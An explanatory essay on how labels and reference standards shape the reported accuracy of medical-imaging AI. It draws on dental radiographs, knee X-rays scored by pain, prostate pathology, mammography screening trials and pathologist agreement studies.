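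Dentistry has unusually good evidence on how a clinician's reading can differ from the disease. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, usually caused by bacteria in the root canal. It destroys bone, which can leave a dark patch, called a radiolucency, on an X-ray. Dentists normally look for it on a periapical radiograph, a small X-ray of a few teeth and the surrounding bone. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) collects studies that compare these radiographs with better scans and with tissue from the jaw. It then examines where 44 studies of AI for the disease got their labels.

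### Disease that the image does not show

The most direct evidence comes from human cadavers. Several raters read images of 67 teeth without knowing the tissue results, and the researchers compared their readings with tissue sections. The raters' sensitivity, the share of confirmed disease they detected, was 0.27 with a single digital radiograph, 0.38 with extra views from a different angle, and 0.89 with cone-beam CT (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan of the jaw.

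The exact figures may not hold for living patients, and there is little human evidence checked against tissue. In an experiment on dogs, radiographs did much better than those figures suggest, with a sensitivity of 0.77, compared with 0.91 for CBCT. Nobody has measured how often radiographs miss tissue-confirmed disease in living people, so clinical studies use CBCT as the reference standard, meaning the result they treat as correct when scoring a test. In one such study of 1,508 teeth, sensitivity was 0.55 for periapical radiographs and 0.28 for panoramic radiographs, which show both jaws in one picture.

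The missed lesions tend to be small. A radiograph flattens the jaw into two dimensions, so dense outer bone can hide a cavity in the spongy bone inside. In a computer simulation based on a detailed scan of one jaw, lesions confined to spongy bone were invisible below 1 mm at the incisors, 2 mm at the premolars and 3 mm at the molars. The effect of location is less certain, because a clinical study of 129 roots found that readers identified lesions in spongy bone nearly as often as those in the outer bone. Still, if most readers miss the same small lesions, the error is systematic, and collecting more readings will not remove it.

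Some of this disease may leave traces in the radiograph that people don't use. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which measurements of image texture distinguished healthy areas from areas where CBCT showed a lesion but the radiograph appeared normal. A model trained on CBCT results might learn to use those traces. A model trained on human readings of the radiographs is penalised for using them, because such areas are labelled "healthy".

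An image can also show something that looks like the disease but isn't. In a 20-year series of 1,611 lesions around tooth roots, 90 (5.6%) did not come from a diseased tooth. In a series of 236 surgical biopsy reports, 100 (42.4%) did not, and these included cysts and tumours. The second percentage is higher partly because surgeons select the cases they operate on. Root canal treatment would not cure such lesions, but a model trained to find dark patches would still flag them.

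Brady and Neri (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, describe a similar problem with chest scans. Coronavirus infection can cause hazy patches in the lungs, but so can other conditions, and doctors need further tests to tell them apart. If most of the hazy scans in a training set come from a period when coronavirus was the usual cause, the model may go on diagnosing coronavirus in patients who have something else. The labels in that training set could all be correct and still give diagnoses that the scans alone can't establish.

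### Findings that readers miss or dispute

Even specialists often disagree about what a radiograph shows. In the largest blinded comparison that Alkhattab and Bokhary found, a dental radiologist and an endodontist (a specialist in root canals) read 1,717 periapical radiographs and disagreed on 377 teeth, or 22%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.56. One of them must have been wrong about each disputed tooth, so their average error rate was at least 11%. It could be much higher, because both may have been wrong about teeth they agreed on.

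In another study, six observers read 150 radiographs of molars twice and had agreement scores of only 0.34 and 0.35. A different group of readers reached 0.88 for the same task on CBCT scans. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the radiographs rather than from careless reading. The study of the two specialists likewise attributed their disagreement to other anatomy hiding changes in the bone.

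Experts can also overlook things in plain view. Kleinberg et al. describe an experiment in which researchers superimposed a gorilla on the last of a set of images and asked radiologists to review the set. A large share of the radiologists did not notice the gorilla.

Human errors can also follow a pattern. Kleinberg et al. imagine software that learns to call balls and strikes from baseball umpires' decisions. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call a shorter, wider oval. The software would learn the oval, and it would score well if its developers tested it against more umpires' calls.

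### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. focus mainly on the difference between what a radiologist says about an X-ray on one occasion and what the same radiologist would conclude on reflection. The developer wants to know a mental state, here the expert's considered opinion, but has data only on behaviour and must infer one from the other. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires physics, since the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. A written diagnosis also needs interpretation, but this is easier to overlook because the diagnosis already looks like an opinion.

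Kleinberg et al. give three examples of how a diagnosis can depart from a radiologist's expertise. Studies suggest that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Radiologists may also ignore how common each condition is (its base rate). After several negative X-rays in a row, they may feel that a positive one is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Kleinberg et al. know of no medical algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and say developers typically don't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

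They argue that a model trained on the diagnoses will automate all of these biases. That is probably too strong, because a model copies errors more closely when they are related to the image. The effect of a streak of negatives depends on which patients happened to come earlier, so it is close to random among similar X-rays. Fatigue is similar if scans reach radiologists in no particular order. Suppose that a radiologist misses 20% of pneumonias at the start of a shift, rising steadily to 25% at the end. The model learns as if from someone who always misses 22.5%, which lowers its outputs slightly but leaves the ranking of patients intact. Fatigue would do more damage if tired readers mainly missed faint lesions. Neglect of base rates is the most worrying of the three. A radiologist who reads a certain shadow as a rare disease, when it usually has a harmless cause, will make the same mistake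 on every similar scan, and the model will learn it.

Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the consequences for automated expertise comparable to their evidence for social media, which comes from an audit of Facebook. Facebook's Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower, and vice versa, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, did not show this bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The audit suggests that quick behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want, and that slower behaviour is a better one.

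The first remedy is to collect several measures of behaviour. On social media, a click is nearly automatic, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more thought. A developer should distrust clicks on content for which these measures diverge. A hospital might compare radiologists' first reports with their later corrections, although Kleinberg et al. work out the idea only for social media. Giving more weight to the slower behaviour would reduce the bias but not remove it, because even the slowest behaviour in the data may be partly automatic. To estimate what people would choose with still more thought, a developer needs a mathematical model of how bias changes with deliberation.

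Their other main remedy is to gather a small sample of considered judgements. Social media companies already survey some of their users, and a developer can use the answers to learn how clicks relate to satisfaction, then apply the result to similar users and posts. Similarly, a hospital could ask rested radiologists to reread several hundred scans without time pressure, see where they disagree with the routine reports, and correct the model for those kinds of scan.

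Such corrections can be useful even if they are incomplete. People tend to click on the top search results whether or not those are the best. Researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it. But Kleinberg et al. know of no general formal technique for solving inversion problems. They think psychology has plenty of relevant insights, but that few have been modelled mathematically and that methods for building such models into machine learning do not yet exist.

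A complete solution would still give only an expert's best opinion of the image. In the cadaver study, raters working under research conditions found about a quarter of the disease from a single radiograph.

### The labels in 44 studies

Most developers of AI for apical periodontitis nevertheless rely on readings of the image itself. In 33 of the 44 studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, the model was given a same-image label, meaning a human reading of the image it received. In one more study, which used a public dataset, they could not determine where the labels came from. Together, these 34 studies are 77% of the total. Two others combined a reading of the image with further information.

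Only eight studies used an independent reference, meaning one based on information the model did not receive. Five of these checked ordinary radiographs against CBCT, and one checked them against tissue. The other two used the later outcome of treatment, which tests whether a model can predict healing, not whether it can detect an existing lesion.

Better images did not lead to better labels. Eleven studies gave the model CBCT scans, but none had a fully independent reference. Ten used human readings of the same scans, and the eleventh used pathology reports for a minority of cases and CBCT reports for the rest.

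Only 17 of the studies reported how well the people who made the labels agreed with each other, and in one case the kappa was as low as 0.27. Only seven broke down their results by lesion size, although readers tend to miss small lesions. The choice of test cases can therefore make a model look better than it is. *Deep Learning-Based Periapical Lesion Detection on Panoramic Radiographs* (Szabó, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product called Diagnocat on 308 teeth with lesions and 308 without. It found 77.9% of the lesions and raised no false alarms. The test included only clearly visible lesions, so it could not measure how the product handles ones that are hard to see.

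Alkhattab and Bokhary's counts have limits because they come from a narrative review rather than a systematic one. They searched only one database, capped the number of records from each search, registered no protocol in advance, and developed their categories as they read. They used an AI model to help with screening and coding, and no second person repeated that work, though they checked every classification of a reference standard against the wording of the study. Five of the studies also share a labelling platform, some of their authors, or both. The 77% figure therefore describes these 44 studies, not the whole field. But the general pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the search, since another review they cite found that all 47 of its studies used human expert interpretation as the reference.

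### From agreement to detection

When the test labels are readings, a reported sensitivity of 0.90 means that the model flagged 90% of the teeth that the readers flagged. This sensitivity is $P(M=1 \mid H=1)$. A dentist wants to know $P(M=1 \mid Y^*=1)$, the share of diseased teeth that the model flags. Alkhattab and Bokhary give a formula that connects the two.

Readers either flag a diseased tooth or miss it. Let $\mathrm{Se}_H$ be the share that they flag. The model's sensitivity for the disease is then exactly

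$$P(M=1 \mid Y^*=1) = P(M=1 \mid H=1, Y^*=1)\,\mathrm{Se}_H + P(M=1 \mid H=0, Y^*=1)\,(1-\mathrm{Se}_H)$$

A test against readings doesn't reveal either of the probabilities involving $M$ on the right, because nobody recorded $Y^*$. It reveals only how often the model flags the teeth that readers flagged, $\mathrm{Se}_{AI}$, and how often it flags the teeth that readers cleared, $1-\mathrm{Sp}_{AI}$, where $\mathrm{Sp}_{AI}$ is the reported specificity. Putting these in place of the unknown probabilities gives

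$$\mathrm{Se}_{true} = \mathrm{Se}_{AI}\cdot \mathrm{Se}_H + (1-\mathrm{Sp}_{AI})(1-\mathrm{Se}_H)$$

Suppose a model has a reported sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, and its readers have the 0.27 sensitivity found in the cadaver study. The first term is 0.90 × 0.27, or 0.243, and the second is 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.015, so the model's sensitivity for the disease would be about 0.26. This result depends heavily on the readers' sensitivity.

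| Source of the readers' sensitivity | $\mathrm{Se}_H$ | Reported sensitivity | Sensitivity for the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadavers, single film radiograph | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Cadavers, single digital radiograph | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Cadavers, digital radiographs from different angles | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Living patients, judged against CBCT | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The substitution is valid only if the disease affects the model's output solely through the human label. This assumes that, among the teeth readers flagged, the model flags those with disease at the same rate as those without, and that the same is true among the teeth readers cleared. Alkhattab and Bokhary therefore call the result a scenario and warn against using it to correct any published figure.

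An example shows how far the truth could differ from the scenario. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 teeth are diseased, and that readers flag 270 of these and no healthy teeth. The model flags 243 of the 270, along with 2% of the 9,730 teeth that the readers cleared, or about 195. The test counts all of these cleared teeth that the model flags as false alarms, even though 730 of the 9,730 are diseased.

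If the model flags cleared teeth regardless of disease, about 15 of the 195 cleared teeth it flags are diseased, and its sensitivity is 26%. If it misses every lesion the readers missed, none of the 195 are diseased, and its sensitivity is 24%. If it can detect lesions the readers missed, all 195 might be diseased, and its sensitivity would be 44%. The reported scores are 0.90 and 0.98 in every case, so they cannot show whether the 195 flags are missed lesions or false alarms. The range is wider for a rarer disease. If only 1% of the teeth were diseased, the model's extra flags could cover every lesion the readers missed, and its sensitivity could be as high as 97%.

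A reported sensitivity can even be too low. In the earlier pneumonia example, the positive reports covered 80 of the 100 sick patients and 45 healthy ones. A perfect model would flag all 100 sick patients, but only 80 of the 125 with a positive report, so its reported sensitivity would be 64%. A model that copied every report would score 100%, so a developer using this test would choose it over the perfect model.

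### One product and two reference standards

Scores for Diagnocat, the product that Szabó and colleagues tested, can vary widely. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis* (Issa, Jaber and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 20 periapical radiographs showing 60 teeth. An expert and a trainee read the same radiographs and judged 13 of the teeth unhealthy. Diagnocat flagged 12 of those 13, a sensitivity of 92.3%.

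*The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025) tested Diagnocat on 339 teeth that had both radiographs and CBCT scans. Two endodontists, who did not know the radiograph results, found lesions around 121 of the teeth on the CBCT scans. Diagnocat flagged 58 of these from the radiographs, a sensitivity of 47.9%. Two other endodontists, who read the same radiographs without the scans, found 79, or 65.3%.

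The change of reference standard may not explain the whole drop from 92.3% to 47.9%, because the two studies differ in other ways. Nearly all the teeth in the later study were molars, where anatomy makes lesions harder to see, and all the teeth were due for root canal treatment. The earlier study was also very small, with 12 successes out of 13, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%.

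The later study, by Allihaibi and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because it has both a CBCT result and a human reading of the radiograph for every tooth. Its totals imply the following counts.

| CBCT result | Clinicians' reading of the radiograph | Diagnocat flagged | Diagnocat did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | 57 | 22 |
| Lesion | No lesion | 1 | 41 |
| No lesion | Lesion | 0 | 5 |
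| No lesion | No lesion | 10 | 203 |

The clinicians flagged 84 teeth, and Diagnocat flagged 57 of those, so its sensitivity against their readings was 68%. Using CBCT as the reference standard instead, for the same teeth and software, lowered its sensitivity by 20 percentage points, to 48%. The remaining 24 points of the difference between the two studies are between scores that both use radiograph readings as the reference, so they must come from other differences between the studies or from chance.

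These counts also allow a rare check of the formula. Diagnocat's specificity against the clinicians' readings was 95.7%, and the clinicians' own sensitivity was 65.3%. The formula then predicts a sensitivity of 46% for Diagnocat, close to the actual 48%. The formula's assumptions were roughly right here, but one product tested on one set of teeth can't show that it works in general.

Diagnocat found only one of the 42 lesions that the clinicians missed. Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that training the software on experts' annotations of radiographs led it to copy human patterns of diagnosis, including their limitations. The result also depends on the cutoff, since Diagnocat normally highlights only lesions it rates as more than 50% likely. With a cutoff of 30%, it found 85 of the 121 lesions, six more than the clinicians, so it must have caught at least six that they had missed. But its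 false alarms rose from 10 to 48.

A model might detect disease that clinicians miss. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions* (2026), people reading ordinary radiographs found 65 of the 101 lesions visible on CBCT scans. An AI system found 85, including 27 of the 36 that the readers had missed. If the AI used the same radiographs as the readers, this is good evidence that software can detect lesions that people miss. If it used the CBCT scans, it had better images, and the comparison shows little about the software.

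### Shared blind spots

Researchers who study diagnostic tests distinguish several faults in a reference standard, and the remedies differ. One is incorporation bias, which arises when the result of the test under evaluation becomes part of the reference standard. For example, a radiologist might see markings from the software being tested on a scan before labelling it. The label then tends to agree with the software, which raises the software's score. Hiding the software's output from the radiologist prevents this.

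A reference standard is imperfect if it gets some cases wrong, whatever the reason. An independent reference improves a test but can still be imperfect. CBCT, for example, is independent of a periapical radiograph but misses about a tenth of the disease found by examining tissue. It is less accurate for teeth that already have root fillings and for patients who move during the scan.

A shared blind spot arises when the model and the reader both depend on the same image. If the image doesn't show a lesion, both will miss it, even if neither has seen the other's answer. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study among the 44 that described using the model's output to make the labels, so they conclude that the main problem is shared blind spots rather than incorporation bias. Hiding the model's output from readers doesn't fix a shared blind spot. Pooling data from more hospitals doesn't fix it either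 if they all label radiographs by looking at them, because this only adds more labels of the same kind. To expose the blind spot, the test has to use information that the model did not receive.

Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend giving CBCT scans to a subsample of patients, chosen by a known rule, rather than to every patient, and correcting the results statistically. The scans cost more and use more radiation, and many clinics don't have the equipment. If researchers accepted only CBCT as a reference, they could validate models only in places that can afford it. Researchers who can't scan even a subsample can calculate how their results would change under different assumptions about the readers' errors and how far the model shares them. Researchers can also keep graded labels, such as "probably normal", instead of labelling every doubtful case yes or no.

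Developers can also train a model on biopsies or patients' symptoms instead of clinicians' readings, which changes what the model learns as well as how they score it.

### When a reading of the image is enough

Defenders of same-image labels can reply that many of these models are only meant to find what is visible. If the target is a dark patch on a radiograph, an expert's reading of that radiograph is the natural reference standard, and a CBCT scan would measure something else. A dentist might well want software that points out visible patches that could be overlooked in a busy clinic.

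Alkhattab and Bokhary accept this. They consider a same-image label adequate if the researchers state that the target is a visible finding and report the result as agreement with expert readers. They object to studies that measure this agreement and then describe it as detection of apical periodontitis. A dentist who believes that software detects 90% of the disease may be reassured by a negative result. But in one pooled analysis that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, a tooth that looked healthy on a digital radiograph had only a 42% chance of being free of the disease. Health economists may also use the 90% figure to calculate whether the software is worth its cost.

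The reply also covers less than it seems to, because readers often disagree about what is visible. When two specialists differ on 22% of teeth, one person's reading is an unreliable guide even to whether a dark patch is present. Brady and Neri recommend combining the interpretations of several radiologists, which reduces such errors. That may be all a developer needs to label a visible finding, but if the label is meant to record the disease, combining readings makes it more consistent without adding information that the image lacks.

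### What reporting standards require

CLAIM is the best-known checklist of what to disclose when publishing research on AI in medical imaging. Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024) updated it with a panel of 72 experts in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They ask researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", on the grounds that "ground truth" suggests certainty when the label may be uncertain.

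Five of CLAIM's 44 items deal with the reference standard. Authors should describe how they obtained it in enough detail for others to repeat the process, and explain why they chose it over the alternatives, including its potential errors, biases and limitations. They should also report the number and qualifications of the annotators, how the annotators labelled the test set, and how disagreements were measured or resolved.

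STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy more generally. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues consulted more than 240 people to develop it, and added or changed 18 items in an older checklist (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should report who annotated the data and how, what the reference standard was and why they chose it, and whether the people who determined it could see clinical information or the results of the test under evaluation.

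That last item would expose incorporation bias but not a shared blind spot. Two radiologists who label X-rays without seeing the software's output fully satisfy it, even though they looked at the same X-rays as the software. CLAIM comes closer because it requests errors and limitations, and researchers who take that seriously should mention that their labellers could see only what the model saw. But CLAIM doesn't explicitly request that disclosure, and researchers can comply by writing that expert consensus was the most practical choice.

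Many authors don't document that they followed a checklist. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers on AI in medical imaging, in which only 12 included a completed CLAIM checklist. In another 70, the authors mentioned following the checklist but provided no proof.

Alkhattab and Bokhary propose adding one requirement to the CLAIM item on the choice of reference standard. Authors would have to state whether they established the reference independently of the test being evaluated. If they did not, they would report agreement with expert readers instead of detection of the disease.

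## Training on biopsies, symptoms and later illness instead of readings

A developer can keep the same images and network and change only the label. A network trained on biopsy results instead of radiologists' grades estimates how often biopsies find cancer in patients with similar images. It still receives only the image, so the new label helps only if the image contains signs of disease that radiologists overlook or misjudge.

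### Patients' pain as the label for a knee X-ray

Radiologists usually grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago from studies of white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain comes either from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure. The right treatment depends on which it is, because surgery and physical therapy can only help with causes inside the knee.

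In 2021, researchers in computer science, economics and public health tested these explanations by changing the label. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Each observation included an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and a pain score from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. The score runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain.

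The researchers trained a network on 2,877 patients to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, and held back the other 1,295 for testing. They also trained it to predict the radiologist's grade and 18 other features that radiologists score, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The training therefore still used human readings, but pain was the main label.

Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the difference only to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting instead for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. The pattern was similar for income and education.

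| Patients compared | Difference in pain score | Share accounted for by radiologists' grades | Share accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network seems to have found something in the X-rays that radiologists do not score. Radiologists' grades and the other standard features together explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions. When the researchers predicted pain from both the grade and the network's output, the grade's contribution was no longer statistically significant. About a fifth of the observations also had an MRI scan, and disparities in pain remained after the researchers adjusted for radiologists' readings of the scans, so a better image did not have the same effect as a new label.

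The network is still a poor guide to any one patient's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not determine which features of the knee it used. They also calculated how many of Black patients' knees would be considered for surgery if the criteria were severe pain and severe disease. The share is 11% if the radiologist's grade defines severe disease and 22% if the network's score does. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons made their decisions or on whether the additional patients would benefit.

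### Reported pain is also a proxy

A pain score is a person's answer to a questionnaire, so it can depend on stress, mood and how the person interprets the scale. Many people with visible joint damage feel little pain, and many with severe pain have little visible damage. If the model is meant to measure joint damage, the pain score could be a worse label than the radiologist's grade.

However, the network can only learn about pain that is connected to the X-ray. Stress unrelated to the image acts as random error and averages out over similar knees. Race is a greater concern because, if X-rays contain clues to it, a network could learn to predict more pain for Black patients whatever the cause of that pain. The 43% would then be partly circular, because the score would account for the racial disparity by encoding race.

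The researchers found that the network's score predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race. They also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial disparity as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse groups of the same size. About a third of the improvement over the grades therefore remained. The researchers plausibly attribute the rest to the wider range of knees in the diverse groups, but this experiment can't rule out that recognising race contributed.

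The network's score also predicted later pain. Among patients with equal pain at the first visit, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The grades radiologists gave them also tended to worsen more. This suggests the network detected something physical, since a bad mood on the day of the questionnaire would not explain either result.

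Whether pain is a good label depends on the goal. A surgeon replaces a knee mainly to relieve pain, so a pain score is close to the purpose of the operation. A researcher who wants to know how much cartilage a drug has preserved should use a different label.

### The same prostates, labelled by radiologists and pathologists

A biopsy or surgical specimen shows more directly than a reading of a scan whether a patient has cancer. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, compared labels from tissue with labels from scans. They studied 115 men who had an MRI scan and later had their prostates removed. Each prostate was sliced in a 3D-printed mould based on the man's scan, so that the tissue slices lined up with the image slices. A pathologist outlined the cancer on the tissue, and software transferred the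 outlines to the scan.

Radiologists had outlined suspicious areas on the same scans during routine care. The average volume of their outlines was only about 68% of the pathologist's, and 11% of the men had clinically significant cancer but nothing outlined by the radiologists on their scans. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who made their outlines before anyone had examined the tissue.

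The researchers trained four network designs on 75 of the men, once with each kind of label. They tested the networks on the other 40 men against every kind of label, and on a second group of men who had had biopsies but not surgery. The only labels for this second group were radiologists' outlines confirmed by biopsy. The table gives the AUC for detecting cancer.

| Network design | Scored on pathologist's labels: trained on radiologists | Scored on pathologist's labels: trained on pathologist | Scored on radiologists' labels: trained on radiologists | Scored on radiologists' labels: trained on pathologist |
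|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPCNet | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Branched U-Net | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

For three of the four designs, the better training label depended on which label the test used. A hospital with only radiologists' outlines would have concluded that pathology labels made its software slightly worse. The two tests used different men, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole reversal. But Bhattacharya and colleagues give a good reason to expect one. Radiologists' outlines omit some cancers, so a network that finds those cancers is scored as wrong. In the second group, the SPCNet networks trained on either label had the same sensitivity, 0.70, but specificity was 0.73 with the pathologist's labels and 0.85 with the radiologists'. Some of the extra alarms may have been cancers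 the radiologists missed and others mistakes, but the radiologists' labels count both as false alarms.

These differences are small for a test on 40 men, and the results varied a lot from man to man. One reason for the modest improvement is that the researchers had already used the tissue to remove false alarms from the radiologists' labels, so the pathologist's labels could only add cancers and correct their size. Another is that a network can outperform the people it copies. The radiologists' outlines had an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.84 when scored against the labels from tissue, whereas the SPCNet network trained on those outlines reached 0.87 against the pathologist's labels. Part of that advantage is an artefact, because AUC favours a graded output over a yes-or-no outline.

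The pathologist's labels were also incomplete, because the pathologist skipped some slices that contained cancer to save time. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tried labels from an algorithm that grades prostate tissue, and these covered every slice. For three of the four designs, training on the algorithm's outlines of whole tumours gave a higher AUC than training on the pathologist's labels, even when the pathologist's labels were the reference.

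### Suspicion grades and biopsies in breast screening

Radiologists use a scale called BI-RADS to grade how suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays) look. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2022) compares these grades with biopsy results as possible labels. Grades are available for far more mammograms because most women never need a biopsy. But grades are more subjective, and a network trained on them may flag a healthy breast that looks suspicious.

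Ueda and colleagues therefore chose pathology. Their network found every cancer in two test sets, with fewer than one false mark for every two images. However, they had excluded images of cancerous breasts in which radiologists could find no sign of the cancer, even with the biopsy and surgical reports. This removed 49 of the 274 images of cancerous breasts (18%) from the hospital test set. Radiologists' readings therefore still affected which images were included, and the 100% detection rate applies only to cancers that people could see.

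A much larger study had a similar restriction. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.19 million mammograms from the German screening programme. A biopsy had confirmed every cancer, and the women in the healthy group had a clear follow-up at least two years later. Both labels are better than a single reading, but the study included only cancers that screening had found, so it left out interval cancers, which come to light between a negative screen and the next one.

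Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, so Leibig and colleagues treated the pair as having found 100% of the cancers. At two sites that had supplied no training data, a single radiologist found 87.2% of those cancers and the software found 84.6%. Leibig and colleagues justify this standard on the grounds that their software assists individual radiologists before the two readings are combined. The comparison can show whether the software catches cancers that one reader misses and the other finds, but not what it would do with a cancer that both missed.

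### Cancers that appear after a negative screen

Some of those shared misses are later found as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They are usually found because of what happens to the woman later, not because somebody rereads her mammogram. An interval cancer can therefore show that two radiologists and a network were all wrong to call a mammogram normal, an error that a test based on their agreement cannot detect.

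Some tumours grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly clear, so an interval cancer isn't always a mistake. A fair comparison therefore needs two similar groups of women, one screened with AI and one without. The MASAI trial by Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to these two groups. Lund University explains that in the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

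The final results came out in January 2026 and showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than with ordinary double reading, for which the medical reference service epocrates gives a figure of 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial* reports that earlier results had shown 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work.

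Some coverage overstated the result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI support reduces the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. That is a difference between about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 19% more. The trial's formal conclusion was that AI support is not inferior to double reading, which is still valuable because the AI group needed much less of the radiologists' time.

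The 73.8% also helps estimate how much the German study could have missed. Suppose double reading finds the same share of cancers in Germany as in Sweden. Software that finds 84.6% of the cancers found by double reading would then find 62% of all cancers if it missed every interval cancer, and 89% if it found every one. The upper figure is unrealistic because some interval cancers were not yet there to find. But software anywhere in this range would get the same score on a test that leaves out interval cancers.

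The published Swedish figures imply that screening detected about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with double reading and 6.4 with AI support. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. So for every seven extra cancers found at screening, roughly one fewer appeared over the following two years. The other six might have surfaced later, at the next screen, or never. The ratio is very uncertain because there were few interval cancers, but it shows why a higher detection rate is not enough to prove a benefit.

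Larger trials may help to settle this. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

Another approach is to use AI to choose who gets a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI judged to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan. This is strong evidence that MRI finds cancers that mammography missed in these women. It doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on the AI's selection, because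 MRI might also find missed cancers in women chosen another way.

### Pathologists disagree too

All of these studies rely on a pathologist to decide what is cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested how consistent such decisions are. Each of 115 US pathologists examined 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. The researchers compared the pathologists' 6,900 diagnoses with those of a panel of three experts, who had each examined every slide alone before discussing those they disagreed on.

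There were four possible diagnoses. The mildest was benign tissue without atypia, meaning without abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer. Next came atypia, then ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them. The most serious was invasive cancer.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis |
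|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reports that many pathologists were unhappy with the suggestion that nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. The overall figure is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases and the participants had to decide from a single slide. Atypia and DCIS made up 60% of the set and invasive cancer only 10%, although nearly a quarter of US breast biopsies show invasive cancer.

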